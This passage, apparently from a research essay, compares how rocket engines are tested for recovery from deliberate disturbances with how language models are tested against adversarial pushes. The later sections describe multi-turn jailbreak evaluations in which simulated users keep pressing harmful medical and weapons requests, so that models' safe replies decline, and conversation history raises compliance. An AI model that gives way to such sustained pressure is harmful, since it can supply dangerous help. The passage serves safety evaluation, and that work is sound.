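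At that time, every Viking was test-fired before going onto a launcher, so the engine that failed had presumably run acceptably on the ground. L01 had added four successful burns in flight. Taken alone, four successes rule out only failure rates above 53% per engine, so they were weak evidence of reliability.

L02 is a weaker example of a trigger threshold because MPE doesn't say what started the oscillation. A disturbance that the engine had not met on the ground could have triggered it, or it could have started spontaneously. Either could explain why an engine with a good record failed in flight, but only the disturbance would involve a threshold.

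*A model of instability of liquid propellant engine with radial injection* (Schmitt and Lourme, 1981), published the year after the failure, presented a mathematical model of the Viking's instabilities from ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory. The model was linearised, so it kept only effects proportional to the size of the disturbance. Such a model can predict whether small waves grow, which is what engineers need to know if the instability is spontaneous. Like the simplest theory of combustion instability, it can't contain a trigger threshold.

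The engineers changed the injector and, on later versions, the fuel. FlightGlobal credits the new fuel in particular with better combustion stability. By the time the Ariane 4 retired in 2003, 958 Vikings had flown on 144 launchers, and the L02 engine was the only one whose instability had caused a mission to fail. Most of that good record comes from engines that differed from the one that failed.

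### Separating three probabilities

Call it a lasting failure when a push knocks a system out of its normal behaviour and the system does not come back. Its probability is a product of three others:

P(lasting failure) = P(push) × P(excursion, given a push) × P(no recovery, given an excursion)

An excursion is a departure from the baseline band, the range where the system's measurements normally lie. Failures that start without any push need a separate term.

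Two imaginary language models each meet a push in 1% of conversations. The first gives way to 5% of pushes and fails to recover from 20% of those excursions. The second gives way to only 1% of pushes but never recovers. Both have 100 lasting failures per million conversations, but the first also has 400 short lapses that end by themselves, while the second has none. Which model is better depends on how much harm a short lapse does, and their developers should work on different things.

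A pass rate from ordinary conversations can be high because the model resists pushes or because few users push it. In a set of adversarial prompts, every trial is a push, so the pass rate measures how often the model resists those particular prompts. If scoring stops at the first bad answer, neither test measures how often the model recovers afterward.

An engine's running record is hard to interpret because the chance of losing the engine depends on three probabilities: that a disturbance occurs, that it is large enough to upset the chamber pressure, and that the engine then fails to recover. When engineers set off an explosive charge in the engine, they supply the disturbance and make it large enough to upset the pressure, so the first two probabilities are close to one. The test therefore mainly measures the chance that the engine fails to recover.

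Setting off charges in an engine can greatly reduce the testing needed to see a failure. Suppose an engine met a disturbance as large as the charge once in 1,000 flights and failed to recover half the time. On average, engineers would need 2,000 flights to see a failure, but only two tests with charges. They still couldn't work out the risk per flight without knowing how often flights meet such disturbances.

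The third probability also depends on which excursions it covers. A model that resists most pushes leaves its safe behaviour only under the strongest ones, which may also be the hardest to recover from. It could have a higher non-recovery rate than a less resistant model even if it were more likely to recover from any given excursion. To compare the two fairly, a tester would have to start them from similar excursions.

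### What seven recoveries are worth

Recovery tests are poor evidence if all we do is count recoveries. The flight rating injector's average damp time comes from only seven tests. Seven recoveries in seven tests give a 95% upper bound on the non-recovery rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/7), or about 35%. (The 3/n rule, which is inaccurate for small n, gives 43%.) For the injector with the sloping ring, which recovered quickly in all 25 of its tests, the bound is still about 11%. A bound of 5% takes 59 recoveries in a row, and a bound of 1% takes 299. So if engineers were right to trust stability rating, it must be for reasons other than the number of recoveries.

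One reason is that they measured how long each recovery took. If the limit is 100 milliseconds, an engine with seven damp times near 20 and an engine with seven near 95 both pass every test, but no one would trust them equally. Damp times can warn of a failure only if recoveries slow down before one fails. In the amplitude equation, settling time gets noticeably longer only when the disturbance is close to the threshold. Injector 084 recovered quickly from four charges and then failed on the fifth, although its damaged seals may explain that.

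The size of the charge matters more. In the amplitude equation, an engine that recovers from a disturbance of 0.9 must also recover from every smaller one, so a single severe test covers every milder disturbance, including all those that a long quiet run would have sampled. This works only if disturbances can be ranked by size. In engines they can be ranked only roughly, because the direction of a blast and the mode it excites matter as well as its strength. For language models, no ranking is obvious. A model might recover at once from an elaborate jailbreak but not from an hour of patient flattery, and it isn't clear which is the bigger push.

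Engineers also had some physical grounds for expecting the next test to resemble the last. Several related injectors had improved when engineers moved the burning away from the injector face. For the F-1, this support is weaker than it might seem, because the engineers found much of what worked by trial, so their understanding came partly from the same tests it was supposed to support.

If a developer reported that a language model recovered in seven of seven tests, but gave no recovery times, ranking of pushes by severity or explanation of why the model recovered, the report would show little beyond the 35% bound. Running 299 recovery tests on a model costs far less than 299 rocket firings, but it is hard to find 299 pushes that differ enough to count as separate trials.

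## Choosing the disturbance: explosive charges, pulse guns and gas jets

Rocketdyne settled on a 13.5-grain explosive charge for the F-1, but engineers had other ways to disturb an engine, and the choice could change the result. Much of the early reasoning comes from Aerojet-General's work on the Titan II, the rocket that launched NASA's two-person Gemini spacecraft. The company's *Gemini Stability Improvement Program* (1965) explains why engineers stopped waiting for instability to occur on its own. It came at random, so they were rarely ready to record it properly. But a disturbance in the burning had preceded nearly every case. If engineers could produce a disturbance at a chosen moment, they would need only a few tests, so they could fit each one with plenty of sensors. They could also rate an engine by the energy it took to make it unstable.

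The first device that engineers used much was the pulse gun, which Aerojet developed in 1958. It was a short barrel set into the chamber wall, with a powder charge behind a diaphragm made to burst at a known pressure. When the diaphragm burst, a shock wave traveled down the barrel and entered the chamber at a tangent to the wall. Engineers used these tests to give each engine a stability index, based on the chamber pressure and the largest pressure disturbance the engine could take before it went unstable. A higher index meant a more stable engine.

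The gun's pulse entered the chamber at a tangent and pushed the gas around it, much as a spinning tangential mode does, so it was more likely to start that kind of mode than others. An engine could therefore get a good index despite being vulnerable to a mode that the gun didn't trigger. One of Aerojet's injectors is a likely example. It had gone unstable in about 30% of tests, in what engineers thought was a longitudinal mode, but pulse guns had failed to trigger that mode.

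The engineers reasoned that natural disturbances have no preferred direction. One might start when a pocket of mixed propellant burns late and all at once. The Gemini contract therefore required an undirected charge, and Aerojet made one from plastic explosive in a Teflon case, held inside the chamber on an arm. To check that the blast spread evenly, engineers set off a charge in a five-gallon fish tank, photographed it at 980,000 frames a second, and found that the shock wave was spherical.

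Even a spherical blast excites some modes more than others, depending on where it goes off. Engineers tried charges of 220 grains, about 14 grams, on the injector with the 30% record. In the first test, the charge sat midway between the chamber's axis and its wall, just beyond the baffles. The pressure jumped by 250 pounds per square inch (psi) and settled within 15 milliseconds. For the next test, they turned the holder round so that the charge sat where the chamber narrows towards the nozzle, a sensitive place for longitudinal modes. This started an oscillation at 4,300 cycles per second, which badly damaged the baffles. The engineers couldn't identify the mode, so it wasn't clear that they had reproduced the old instability. But the same injector had recovered from a charge in one position and failed with an equal charge in another, and Aerojet-General concluded that a proper rating needed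 charges in several positions.

### How large a charge the hardware could take

Aerojet next looked for the smallest charge that would make the standard Gemini injector unstable, firing one shot for each combination of charge size and position. Near the wall, just beyond the baffle tips, the engine damped the disturbance from a 13.5-grain charge in 12 milliseconds and from a 20-grain charge in 10, but went unstable with 40 grains. At two other positions, it damped the disturbance from a 20-grain charge in 4 milliseconds. Aerojet placed the threshold near the wall between 20 and 40 grains and judged that neither of the other positions was grossly more sensitive.

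The engine's walls limited how large a charge engineers could use. A flight chamber was built from thin coolant tubes, and flying pieces of Teflon dented them. In trials without burning, 80 grains dented the tubes heavily but didn't split them, while 220 grains split many of them wide open. The engineers expected less damage in a running engine, because propellant under pressure would support the tubes and the hot gas would wear the fragments down. They tried 80 grains in a firing, found more damage than expected, and set the limit at 40 grains.

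Heavy uncooled test chambers could withstand larger charges. Even there, 220-grain charges bent a baffle on the new injector, so Aerojet used 100-grain charges to show that the injector recovered. The most severe tests therefore used a chamber that would never fly, and their results apply to the flight engine only if the two chambers behave alike.

The charges were also awkward to use. In several engine tests the Teflon case broke off and went out through the nozzle before the charge exploded, and the bare blasting cap then punched holes in the tubes. Aerojet came to consider charges only marginally reliable after 0.8 seconds in the flame.

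Disturbances can also start in the propellant lines, so Aerojet built a separate device to produce them there. High-pressure nitrogen drove one piston into another that touched the liquid, sending a sharp pulse along the line. Aerojet-General said there was no agreement yet on how large, steep or long such a pulse should be.

### Three devices in one engine

By the mid-1960s different companies preferred different devices, and nobody could convert a result from one into a result from another. Rocketdyne compared three of them for the Air Force. In *Combustion Stability Rating Techniques*, Combs, Hoehn and Webb (1966) first describe the advantages of the older practice of waiting for spontaneous instability. It relies on disturbances that the engine really meets, puts nothing foreign in the chamber, and can give quite repeatable ratings. But it can take a great many tests, and the engineers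 don't learn how large the disturbances were. With a deliberate disturbance they can choose the time and the size, and sometimes fit several into one firing, but they can't be sure that it resembles anything that happens naturally. Combs and colleagues thought the advantages of deliberate disturbances easily outweighed this drawback.

The test chamber was 29 centimetres across and had a baffle with three vanes. It produced about 10,000 pounds of thrust at an average pressure of 150 psi. The tests used two injectors, a triplet, in which two jets of fuel met each jet of oxidiser, and a doublet, in which jets met in pairs. The 86 firings included 148 attempted disturbances, made up of 56 explosive charges, 81 pulse-gun shots and 11 jets of nitrogen or helium.

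The gas jets had no measurable effect on the chamber pressure, even at their strongest, when they delivered nearly a quarter as much gas by weight as the engine's whole propellant flow. High-speed film showed them stirring large eddies between the baffles, and in one test the injector shook with accelerations of more than 250 g, enough to trip the automatic shutdown on many engines. Burning in this chamber was insensitive to being pushed sideways. If Rocketdyne had used only gas jets, both injectors would have passed every test.

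Charges and guns produced pressure waves, and Combs and colleagues could predict the size of the first wave fairly well. Heavier charges made larger waves only up to a point, and a 25-grain charge made a wave no larger than a 13.5-grain one did. Adding powder to the guns also had a limited effect in the running engine. Going from 10 grains to 40 nearly quadrupled the pressure in a tank of still gas but raised it by less than a third in the engine. The weight of explosive was therefore a poor measure of how strongly the engine had been disturbed, and engineers needed to measure the wave itself.

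Pulse-gun waves that measured less than about 40 psi near the point of entry, about a quarter of the average chamber pressure, died out. Above 40 psi, the size of a gun's wave didn't predict whether the engine would recover. The apparent threshold at 40 psi didn't hold for the explosive charges. Two 5.5-grain charges whose waves measured only about 40 psi at the nearest sensors both led to instability that lasted until shutdown.

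### Recovery that looked random

Rocketdyne had expected the engine to recover from nearly every disturbance, because the triplet injector had resisted explosive charges in earlier work. It planned to study how damp times varied with the device used to disturb the engine. The engine recovered from only 4 of 18 charges and about half of the 31 pulse-gun shots. Since the earlier work, Rocketdyne had changed the chamber wall, replaced a fuel-cooled baffle with an uncooled one and reworked the injectors. Any of those changes might explain the difference. If so, the earlier record of recovery applied to a much narrower range of conditions than the engineers had assumed.

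The doublet injector did better, recovering from 19 of 26 charges and 39 of 50 shots. Six of the shots were with a different fuel, and the engine recovered from only three of those. It didn't recover from any charge with that fuel.

Combs and colleagues compared the outcomes with the size of the charge, its position and the strength of the first wave, but could not predict whether the engine would recover. They concluded that recovery "occurred randomly". Lasting instabilities followed both weak and strong waves. With the doublet injector, they set off seven charges midway between the axis and the wall, and only the one with the weakest wave led to lasting instability. They did not regard that case as significant, but it counts against assuming that recovery from one severe disturbance guarantees recovery from milder ones.

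In two engine tests at nearly the same running conditions, engineers fired a pulse gun with the same charge, from the same place and in the same direction, but only one engine recovered. The two pressure records matched closely for about 4 milliseconds, or roughly nine cycles of the first tangential mode. Then the oscillation faded in one engine and grew into a lasting instability in the other.

"Random" here means that nobody found the cause, though the researchers had an idea of when the outcome was decided. The blast burned up the propellant spray already in the chamber, so the pressure surged and held back the incoming flow. The pressure then fell below normal, and fresh propellant rushed in. If the first tangential mode grew strongly enough while the pressure climbed back, two other modes took over and ran until shutdown. Small differences in the spray at that moment could plausibly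 have changed the outcome, though the experiment couldn't test this.

The same records bear on Aerojet's worry about direction. Guns aimed at a tangent mostly started a spinning tangential mode, and charges on the chamber's axis started a radial one. But with the usual fuel, nearly all the lasting instabilities ended up in the same pair of modes, whatever had started them. Their final strength also seemed to depend on the running conditions, not the device. So direction had a large effect in the first few milliseconds but much less effect on the outcome. Position may have mattered more to the outcome, because all three charges on the axis of the doublet injector led to lasting instability. But three is a small sample, and if enough positions are compared, one will look bad by chance.

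### What to do when single tests are unpredictable

Rocketdyne couldn't predict the result of any single shot, but it could tell a better injector from a worse one by repeating the shots. If the two injectors had been equally good at recovering from charges, a gap as large as 19 in 26 against 4 in 18 in the doublet's favour would have arisen by chance only about once in a thousand such comparisons.

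The stability index is hard to interpret if recovery depends partly on chance, because the index assumes that the engine has a trigger threshold. An engine that recovers from three shots in four whatever their size, which is close to the doublet's record, has no such threshold. If engineers test it once at each of several increasing sizes and stop at the first failure, they still have a 25% chance of placing a "threshold" at the first size, 19% at the second and 14% at the third. Such an engine would produce Aerojet's results near the wall, two recoveries and then a failure at 40 grains, about one time in seven. Aerojet may well have found a real threshold, but three shots are too few to establish it. A more informative rating would give the share of recoveries at each size, with enough shots at each to make the share meaningful.

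Combs and colleagues recommended using charges and pulse guns together, and doubted that any one technique could become a universal test. The two devices complemented each other in practice. A charge has to sit in the flame, where it may explode early from the heat or break loose, so Rocketdyne used only one per firing and always set it off first. Guns stay in the wall, and engineers could fire them later in the same run.

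For language models, these findings can only suggest how to design a test. A tester could use several kinds of push, since a model that doesn't respond to one kind may be like the chamber that didn't respond to gas jets. The tester could judge the size of a push by how far it moves the model's behaviour, because the effort put into it may be as misleading as the weight of a charge. It would also be important to repeat each push, because developers usually run models with some randomness in the choice of each token, so the same push at the same point in a conversation can end in recovery once and not the next time.

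### Instabilities that the charges did not trigger

Charges can also fail to trigger an instability that an engine develops spontaneously. *LOX/hydrocarbon rocket engine analytical design methodology development and validation* (Niiya, Walker and colleagues, 1993), a report for NASA, describes about 30 tests of an engine with 50,000 pounds of thrust that burned liquid oxygen and kerosene, as the F-1 did. The engineers ran it at chamber pressures from 240 to 1,750 psi and over a wide range of mixtures, with and without cavities that absorb sound. The engine went unstable in some tests, always spontaneously and in the first tangential mode. The engineers also set off charges that raised the pressure by about 20%, but none of these made the engine unstable.

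Perhaps the charges were too small. The F-1's charge produced a disturbance about five times as large in proportion to chamber pressure. But a disturbance of 20% of chamber pressure isn't obviously too small, since waves of little more than a quarter of the average pressure sometimes led to lasting instability in Rocketdyne's 1966 chamber. Alternatively, this engine may have had no trigger threshold at the settings where it ran quietly, while at other settings even the faintest wave grew. In that case, a larger charge wouldn't have triggered instability at the quiet settings either, and the way to find the unstable settings was to run the engine at them.

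Under either explanation, the charge tests alone would have shown no failures in an engine that sometimes went unstable on its own. Ordinary running revealed the instability that the charges missed, the reverse of what happened with the preliminary F-1 injector. A language model could in principle recover from every push and still start to misbehave on its own in a setting where nobody had pushed it, so a recovery test would have to supplement ordinary pass rates rather than replace them.

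Engines that burned liquid oxygen with methane gave a more mixed result. *LOX/Hydrocarbon Combustion Instability Investigation* (Jensen, Dodson and Claflin, 1989) reports tests of a 40,000-pound-class chamber with no acoustic devices to suppress instability. Five tests went unstable spontaneously in the first tangential mode. Engineers set off charges in three others. The one with colder fuel recovered, and the other two went unstable in the same mode as the spontaneous failures.

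The researchers also tested stability without explosives by gradually cooling the fuel during a firing until the engine became unstable. They used the temperature at that point as a measure of its stability margin. With hydrogen, cooling had usually triggered the first tangential mode. With methane, it triggered a different instability, an oscillation at 14,000 cycles per second, in three tests at temperatures within about 3 °C of one another. That threshold was repeatable, but the spontaneous first tangential instabilities had all occurred with warmer fuel, so engineers who relied on cooling alone would have searched the wrong end of the temperature range for them.

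## Deciding when an engine has recovered

The pressure in a running engine is never perfectly steady. Engineers who disturb an engine therefore have to decide how small an oscillation counts as recovery, and how long the engine may take to get there. The F-1 had its own time limit of 45 milliseconds, but NASA has judged later engines by a general rule from JANNAF, a joint propulsion committee of the US Army, Navy, NASA and Air Force. Rocker, in *Characterization Of Low-Frequency Combustion Stability Of The Fastrac Engine*, gives the formula as

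maximum damp time = 1250 / √f

where the time is in milliseconds and f is the frequency of the oscillation in hertz (cycles per second). There is also a limit on what remains. Once the disturbance has damped out, the pressure may oscillate by no more than 10% of its mean.

Fastrac was a kerosene-and-oxygen engine with 60,000 pounds of thrust that NASA was developing for the X-34 rocket plane. Engineers calculated a frequency of 1,922 hertz for its first tangential mode, so its recovery limit under the general rule was 1250/√1922, or about 29 milliseconds. The same rule would allow 56 milliseconds for a 500-hertz mode like the F-1's, so the F-1's own limit was a little stricter.

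A wave of frequency f is allowed 1.25/√f seconds to die down, which is f × 1.25/√f = 1.25√f cycles. Higher-frequency waves therefore get less time but more cycles. The table applies the rule to a disturbance that starts out as large as the mean chamber pressure and has to shrink to a tenth of that. The charges in both the F-1 and Fastrac produced disturbances of roughly that initial size.

| Frequency | Time allowed | Cycles allowed | Shrinkage needed per cycle |
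|---|---|---|---|
| 65 Hz | 155 ms | 10 | 20% |
| 500 Hz | 56 ms | 28 | 8% |
| 1,922 Hz | 29 ms | 55 | 4% |
| 14,000 Hz | 11 ms | 148 | 1.5% |

The formula does not include the size of the disturbance, although the damp time depends on it. If a wave shrinks by the same proportion in every cycle, it takes 3.3 times as long to fall from 100% of the mean pressure to 10% as from 20% to 10%. An engine that damped the smaller disturbance in 15 milliseconds would need 50 milliseconds for the larger one. At Fastrac's frequency, it would pass the test with the smaller disturbance and fail the other, so a damp time means little unless the engineers also report the size of the disturbance.

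Rocker and Nesman, in *Elimination Of High-Frequency Combustion Instability In The Fastrac Engine Thrust Chamber*, take both limits from the 1973 guidelines in CPIA Publication 247. A successor, Publication 655, followed in 1997. The origin of the number 1250 is harder to find. Rocker uses the formula without deriving it, and the constant seems to have been fitted to experience. Friction along a wall damps sound at a rate proportional to √f, which would explain the formula's shape, but that may be a coincidence. In any case, the limit is a convention among engineers, and an engine that settles in 30 milliseconds isn't physically different from one that settles in 28.

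### Seven charges in the Fastrac chamber

Fastrac had no significant baffles in these tests and relied on acoustic cavities, which are slots around the edge of the injector that absorb sound near a particular frequency. That frequency depends on the slot's shape and the speed of sound in the gas inside it. At first, the engineers cooled the cavities with fuel from 16 holes, each 1.2 millimetres wide.

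The chamber ran at full pressure four times, for 110 seconds in all, without going into the destructive kind of instability. The engineers then set off charges, and in the first three of these tests the oscillation lasted until shutdown. As with the preliminary F-1 injector, the earlier runs had not revealed this problem.

For the fourth test they enlarged the cavities, plugged the cooling holes and used an injector that was more stable but performed somewhat less well. The charge drove the pressure 671 psi above a mean of about 650 psi. Within 10 milliseconds the oscillation had fallen to between 4% and 6% of the mean, which met both limits.

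The engineers then went back to the more efficient injector, keeping the large cavities but unplugging the holes, and the engine became unstable. With the holes plugged again, the oscillation took 50 milliseconds to damp and the pressure resurged from time to time. When they took the chamber apart, they found that six of the 16 plugs had come out. In the last of the seven tests, with the holes plugged, the engine was stable with the same injector design. Each of these results comes from a single test, and recovery can depend partly on chance, but the order of the outcomes fits the explanation that cool gas had put the cavities out of tune.

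Rocker and Nesman describe the 50-millisecond test as stable, with resurging. That is defensible because the wave did die out, which is what "stable" usually means. It is also defensible to call the test a failure, because the guidelines' formula allowed only 29 milliseconds for the wave to die out.

The engineers also had little time to look for late surges. To protect the hardware, the test stand began an automatic shutdown about 50 milliseconds after the signal to fire the charge. By about 600 milliseconds, the falling pressure would have ended any oscillation, whether or not the engine was stable, so these tests could not have caught a surge that came a second later.

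### Comparing an engine with its own quiet running

A pressure record contains many frequencies, and whether an engine is judged to have recovered can depend on which of them the engineers examine. Casiano, Kenny and Hulka point out in *Combustion Stability Evaluation of Artificial Disturbance Dynamic Response* that Publication 655 can be interpreted in more than one way, and that engineers had traditionally relied mainly on their own judgement. They compare three methods. The narrowest filters the record to isolate one mode, another also keeps the extra frequencies that the mode generates when it is strong, and the broadest covers a wide range containing several modes.

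Fastrac's records suggest how much the choice of filter could matter. In the unstable test with all 16 holes open, a steep-fronted spinning wave produced a peak at 2,056 hertz and further peaks at about two, three and four times that frequency. A filter that kept only frequencies near the lowest peak would have left out part of the oscillation. In the first test that passed, the damped mode appeared at 1,543 hertz, well below the calculated 1,922. A narrow filter centred on the calculated frequency might have missed most of it, making the engine seem to recover faster than it did.

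Another problem with the 10% limit is that it is the same for every engine. Suppose the pressure oscillation in an engine is normally 1% of the mean pressure, but settles at 8% after a charge. The engine has met the limit even though something in it has changed.

NASA engineers dealt with this by comparing an engine's pressure oscillations before and after a charge went off. *Signal Processing Methods for Liquid Rocket Engine Combustion Stability Assessments* (Kenny, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes the method for charge tests of the J-2X's gas generator, a small burner whose exhaust drives the engine's pumps. The engineers first measured the oscillation before the charge and calculated a baseline band that covered 95% of it. After the charge, they timed how long the oscillation at a given frequency took to return acceptably to its earlier level, and compared that time with the one recommended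 in Publication 655. They reviewed both stable and unstable configurations, and applied the same techniques to data from Fastrac.

This method compares how smoothly the engine runs with how smoothly it ran just before the disturbance, so nobody has to decide in advance how smooth a good engine should be. For example, an engine that oscillated by 1% before the disturbance and now oscillates by 8% has not recovered.

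Engineers have to choose the band's percentage (95% here), the length of the record used to set it, and a rule for when the oscillation is back inside. One workable rule would be to wait until the share of readings outside the band falls back to about 5% over some fixed stretch of time, since a healthy engine is outside its own 95% band 5% of the time. A rule that the oscillation must never leave the band again would fail almost every good engine. If we took 100 independent readings from an undisturbed engine, the chance that all of them fell inside would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Stopping the clock when the oscillation first re-enters the band would be too lenient, because resurging could follow.

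The bigger weakness is that a rough engine gets a wide band, so an engine that was oscillating badly before the charge can pass by going back to oscillating just as badly. An engine should therefore have to meet the 10% limit as well as return to its band.

I would expect the same trouble with language models.

A tester could use a model's replies before the push to set a baseline band, but a model that was already behaving badly would then count as recovered once it returned to that behavior. The tester would also need an absolute limit on how badly the model can behave.

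### An oscillation that the charge tests missed

After Fastrac had met both limits in its charge tests, the engineers noticed that the chamber pressure oscillated steadily at 522 hertz during a 130-second run with no charge. Rocker and Nesman's *Elimination Of Intermediate-Frequency Combustion Instability In The Fastrac Engine Thrust Chamber* lists 15 successful ordinary runs, 12 of which had an oscillation near 500 hertz. In six of the 15, the pressure oscillated by at least 10% of its mean, but one of those six was at lower pressure and oscillated at 410 hertz.

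Two of the runs over 10% had taken place before the first charge test, so the records already contained evidence of the oscillation. It had never damaged the chamber, and the engineers had been looking for a wave at about four times its frequency.

Whether the oscillation exceeded the limit depends partly on how you measure it. Rocker and Nesman estimated its peak-to-trough size by eye. For the 130-second run, they give about 10% in the text and 11.9% in their table of results. As a root mean square, a kind of average over the whole wave, the same oscillation was only 2%.

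The 522-hertz oscillation was too slow to be one of the chamber's acoustic modes, so the engineers looked in the pipes. It was far stronger in the fuel line than in the chamber, and almost absent from the oxygen line. The fuel passed through a venturi, a narrow throat that controlled the flow, and bubbles forming and collapsing there made a violent noise. The pipe between the venturi and the injector was about 6.7 metres long and, like an organ pipe, had its own resonant frequencies. The engineers calculated one at 526 hertz. The next one down was 430 hertz, reasonably close to the 410 hertz they had seen at lower pressure.

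The 500-hertz oscillation disappeared after the venturi's throat was widened from 15.5 millimetres to 18. In a later 150-second run, the pressure oscillated by only 2.9%. The widening may not explain the whole improvement, because the pressure had oscillated by only 3.0% and 3.9% in two earlier runs, when some of the 500-hertz oscillation was still present. But together with the measurements in the pipes, the result is strong evidence that the venturi was causing the 500-hertz oscillation.

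The venturi was part of the test stand, so the fault Rocker and Nesman had found was in the plumbing, not the thrust chamber. The charge tests had shown only that the chamber would damp a sudden large wave, and that was still true. Steady noise from outside can keep an oscillation going even in a chamber that damps every wave, just as a well-damped bell hums while someone keeps rubbing it.

### What the J-2X tests covered

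NASA wrote this lesson into the requirements for the J-2X. *Status on the Verification of Combustion Stability for the J-2X Engine Thrust* (Casiano, Hinerman and colleagues, 2013) describes a chamber with both baffles and acoustic cavities. Charge tests were the main proof of its stability, but the requirements also covered spontaneous instability and rough combustion, which is strong pressure noise spread over many frequencies.

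To check the gas generator for spontaneous instability, Kenny and colleagues looked at how far a peak in the pressure record stood out and how much its frequency wandered during the test. A sharp, steady tone is more worrying than a broad, wandering one. To check for rough combustion, they tracked a running average of the oscillation's size. Years later, in *Techniques for Liquid Rocket Combustion Spontaneous Stability and Rough Combustion Assessments*, Kenny, Giacomoni and colleagues (2016) compared these measures with data from three more test programmes and identified updates.

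NASA tested three J-2X development engines between June 2011 and April 2014, in series of 21, 13 and 12 tests. Morgan, Hulka and colleagues (2015) report in *Combustion Stability Verification for the Thrust Chamber Assembly of J-2X Developmental Engines* that the engineers disturbed all three with charges and never saw a lasting instability in the thrust chamber. All three engines also met the requirements on rough combustion. A distinct tone appeared in the pressure record under some conditions, but it was weak and the engineers judged the risk minimal.

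Morgan and colleagues add that the engineers did not set off charges under a few of the conditions. For those, the evidence for stability comes from ordinary running and from results under neighbouring conditions. The 46 tests should therefore not be counted as 46 recoveries. Even if the engine had recovered from a charge in every test, the results would not have ruled out a non-recovery rate of up to about 6% by the 95% standard used earlier.

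### Qualification, acceptance and retesting

Before an engine flies, its builder has to show that the design works and that each engine matches the design. *Evaluation and Test Requirements for Liquid Rocket Engines* (Murphy, Thomas and colleagues, 2023), a standard the Aerospace Corporation prepared for the US Space Force, sets out how to do this. Qualification tests a few engines hard to prove the design and the manufacturing process. Acceptance is a shorter firing of every engine before delivery, to catch bad workmanship and check that the engine behaves like the qualified ones. Acceptance tests mostly stay well inside the operating envelope, to avoid wearing out or damaging an engine that is about to fly. The evidence that a particular flight engine would recover from a large disturbance therefore comes mainly from other engines of the same design.

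Under the standard, builders must verify combustion stability by engine test, using the definition of stable operation and the test conditions in Publication 655. This takes one or two engines, depending on which of the publication's approaches they follow, compared with at least four for the whole qualification programme. Builders can count results from earlier development engines if the design is close enough to the final one.

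Murphy and colleagues don't set a total number of tests. They recommend listing everything the engine has to do and running enough tests to verify each item, and they accept that this usually won't give enough data to demonstrate reliability statistically. To compensate, builders have to test beyond the conditions expected in flight. Experience with earlier engines is also a reason not to stop early. For the F-1, the J-2 and the Space Shuttle's main engine, about 10% of the failures in development testing typically appeared only in the last 20% of the tests.

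The rules on operating range are much more specific. Builders draw a box containing every combination of thrust and mixture ratio that the engine could reach in flight, including those caused by unusual conditions at the pump inlets. They divide the box into cells no wider than 5% of maximum power and 5% of the normal mixture ratio. In each cell, the qualification engines must run for at least as long as a flight engine would over its service life. At least one engine must also run 2% beyond the box, usually at its corners. Success there shows only that the engine isn't on the edge of failure at the boundary, so it does not enlarge the box.

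These requirements set running time but don't by themselves require an explosive charge to be set off in every cell. An engine could have run for its full service life in a cell without anyone ever disturbing it there.

A qualification can also lapse. If the builder changes the configuration, a manufacturing process, a supplier, a factory or a procedure, the engine needs what the standard calls delta-qualification, which is new analysis and testing aimed at the change. The government's approval authority can agree that a change needs no new test. But Murphy and colleagues warn that seemingly trivial changes have often had serious unintended effects. Fastrac's six missing plugs are an example.

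Developers change language models too, by retraining them or rewriting their system prompts. Changing only the system prompt shifted Fable 5.1's pass rate. It would be reasonable to treat a recovery result the same way, as applying only to the weights, system prompt and tools tested, until further tests show which changes are harmless.

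## Do chat models recover within a conversation?

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) kept adversarial pressure on language models for much longer than most tests do. They used three models with published weights and two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request whatever the answer. A separate classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

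Salmani and Lewis numbered the messages by depth. The opening request has depth 0, the model's replies have odd depths and the user's later messages have even ones. In the short experiment, each side wrote two versions of every message, so the conversation branched into a tree with 2,048 branches by depth 11, the model's sixth reply. Salmani and Lewis generated ten trees for each model and request, each from a different random seed. A full tree to depth 101 would be too large to generate, so in the long experiment they followed unbranched conversations, 50 for each of 50 seeds, or 2,500 for each model and request.

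| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at depth 11 | Safe at depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Safety began to fall at around depth 3 or 4, then kept falling more gradually. The experiment used only two requests, so it shows that such a decline can happen but not how common it is. The first-reply figures are also imprecise, because each tree contains only two first replies. Ten trees give 20, so the gap between 85% and 100% is three replies.

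### What the falling share implies about recovery

Salmani and Lewis kept the conversation going and kept scoring after a harmful answer, which makes their experiment a test of recovery as well as resistance. Suppose that after a safe reply the next one is unsafe with probability s, and that after an unsafe reply the next one is safe with probability r. If both probabilities stay constant, the share of safe replies settles at

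r / (r + s)

A model that never recovered would have r = 0, and its safe share would fall towards zero. Gemma's safe share on the medical request was 15% at depth 101. If it had levelled off there, slips would be nearly six times as likely as returns.

The same 15% could also come from a mixture in which some conversations stay safe throughout and the rest slip for good. If Gemma never recovered, its fall from 85% to 38% over five replies would need a slip rate of about 15% per reply. If that rate held throughout, only about 0.03% of replies would still be safe at depth 101. So either the model sometimes recovered, or some conversations were far more resistant than others. Telling which would require following individual conversations and counting the recoveries, but Salmani and Lewis report only the share of safe replies at each depth.

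The simulated user never gave up, so the push never fully ended. This makes recovery hard to measure, as it would be in an engine if charges kept going off. The push does seem to have weakened, though. Llama Guard also labelled the user's messages, and the share it labelled safe generally rose. After depths of 30 to 40, that share stayed near or above half for much of the conversation, while the model's replies kept getting less safe. If each reply depended only on the message just before it, milder messages should have brought safer replies. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests and concessions, which stay in the context, keep influencing the model.

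That's plausible, but milder wording may not mean a weaker push. Once a model is helping, the user only has to ask it to go on, and a harmless-looking request for more detail can produce as much harm as the original request. The classifier may also judge late replies more harshly because of what came before them, as Salmani and Lewis acknowledge.

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, tested the influence of history more directly by sending models the same final harmful request with and without the four messages that led up to it. For requests about illegal activities, GPT-4o Mini complied 0.7% of the time without the history and 33.5% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied slightly less often with the history, and GPT-5 Mini's compliance with requests for offensive content fell from 79% to 68%. A conversation's history can therefore raise or lower compliance, depending on the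 model and the kind of request.

### When the attacker stops asking

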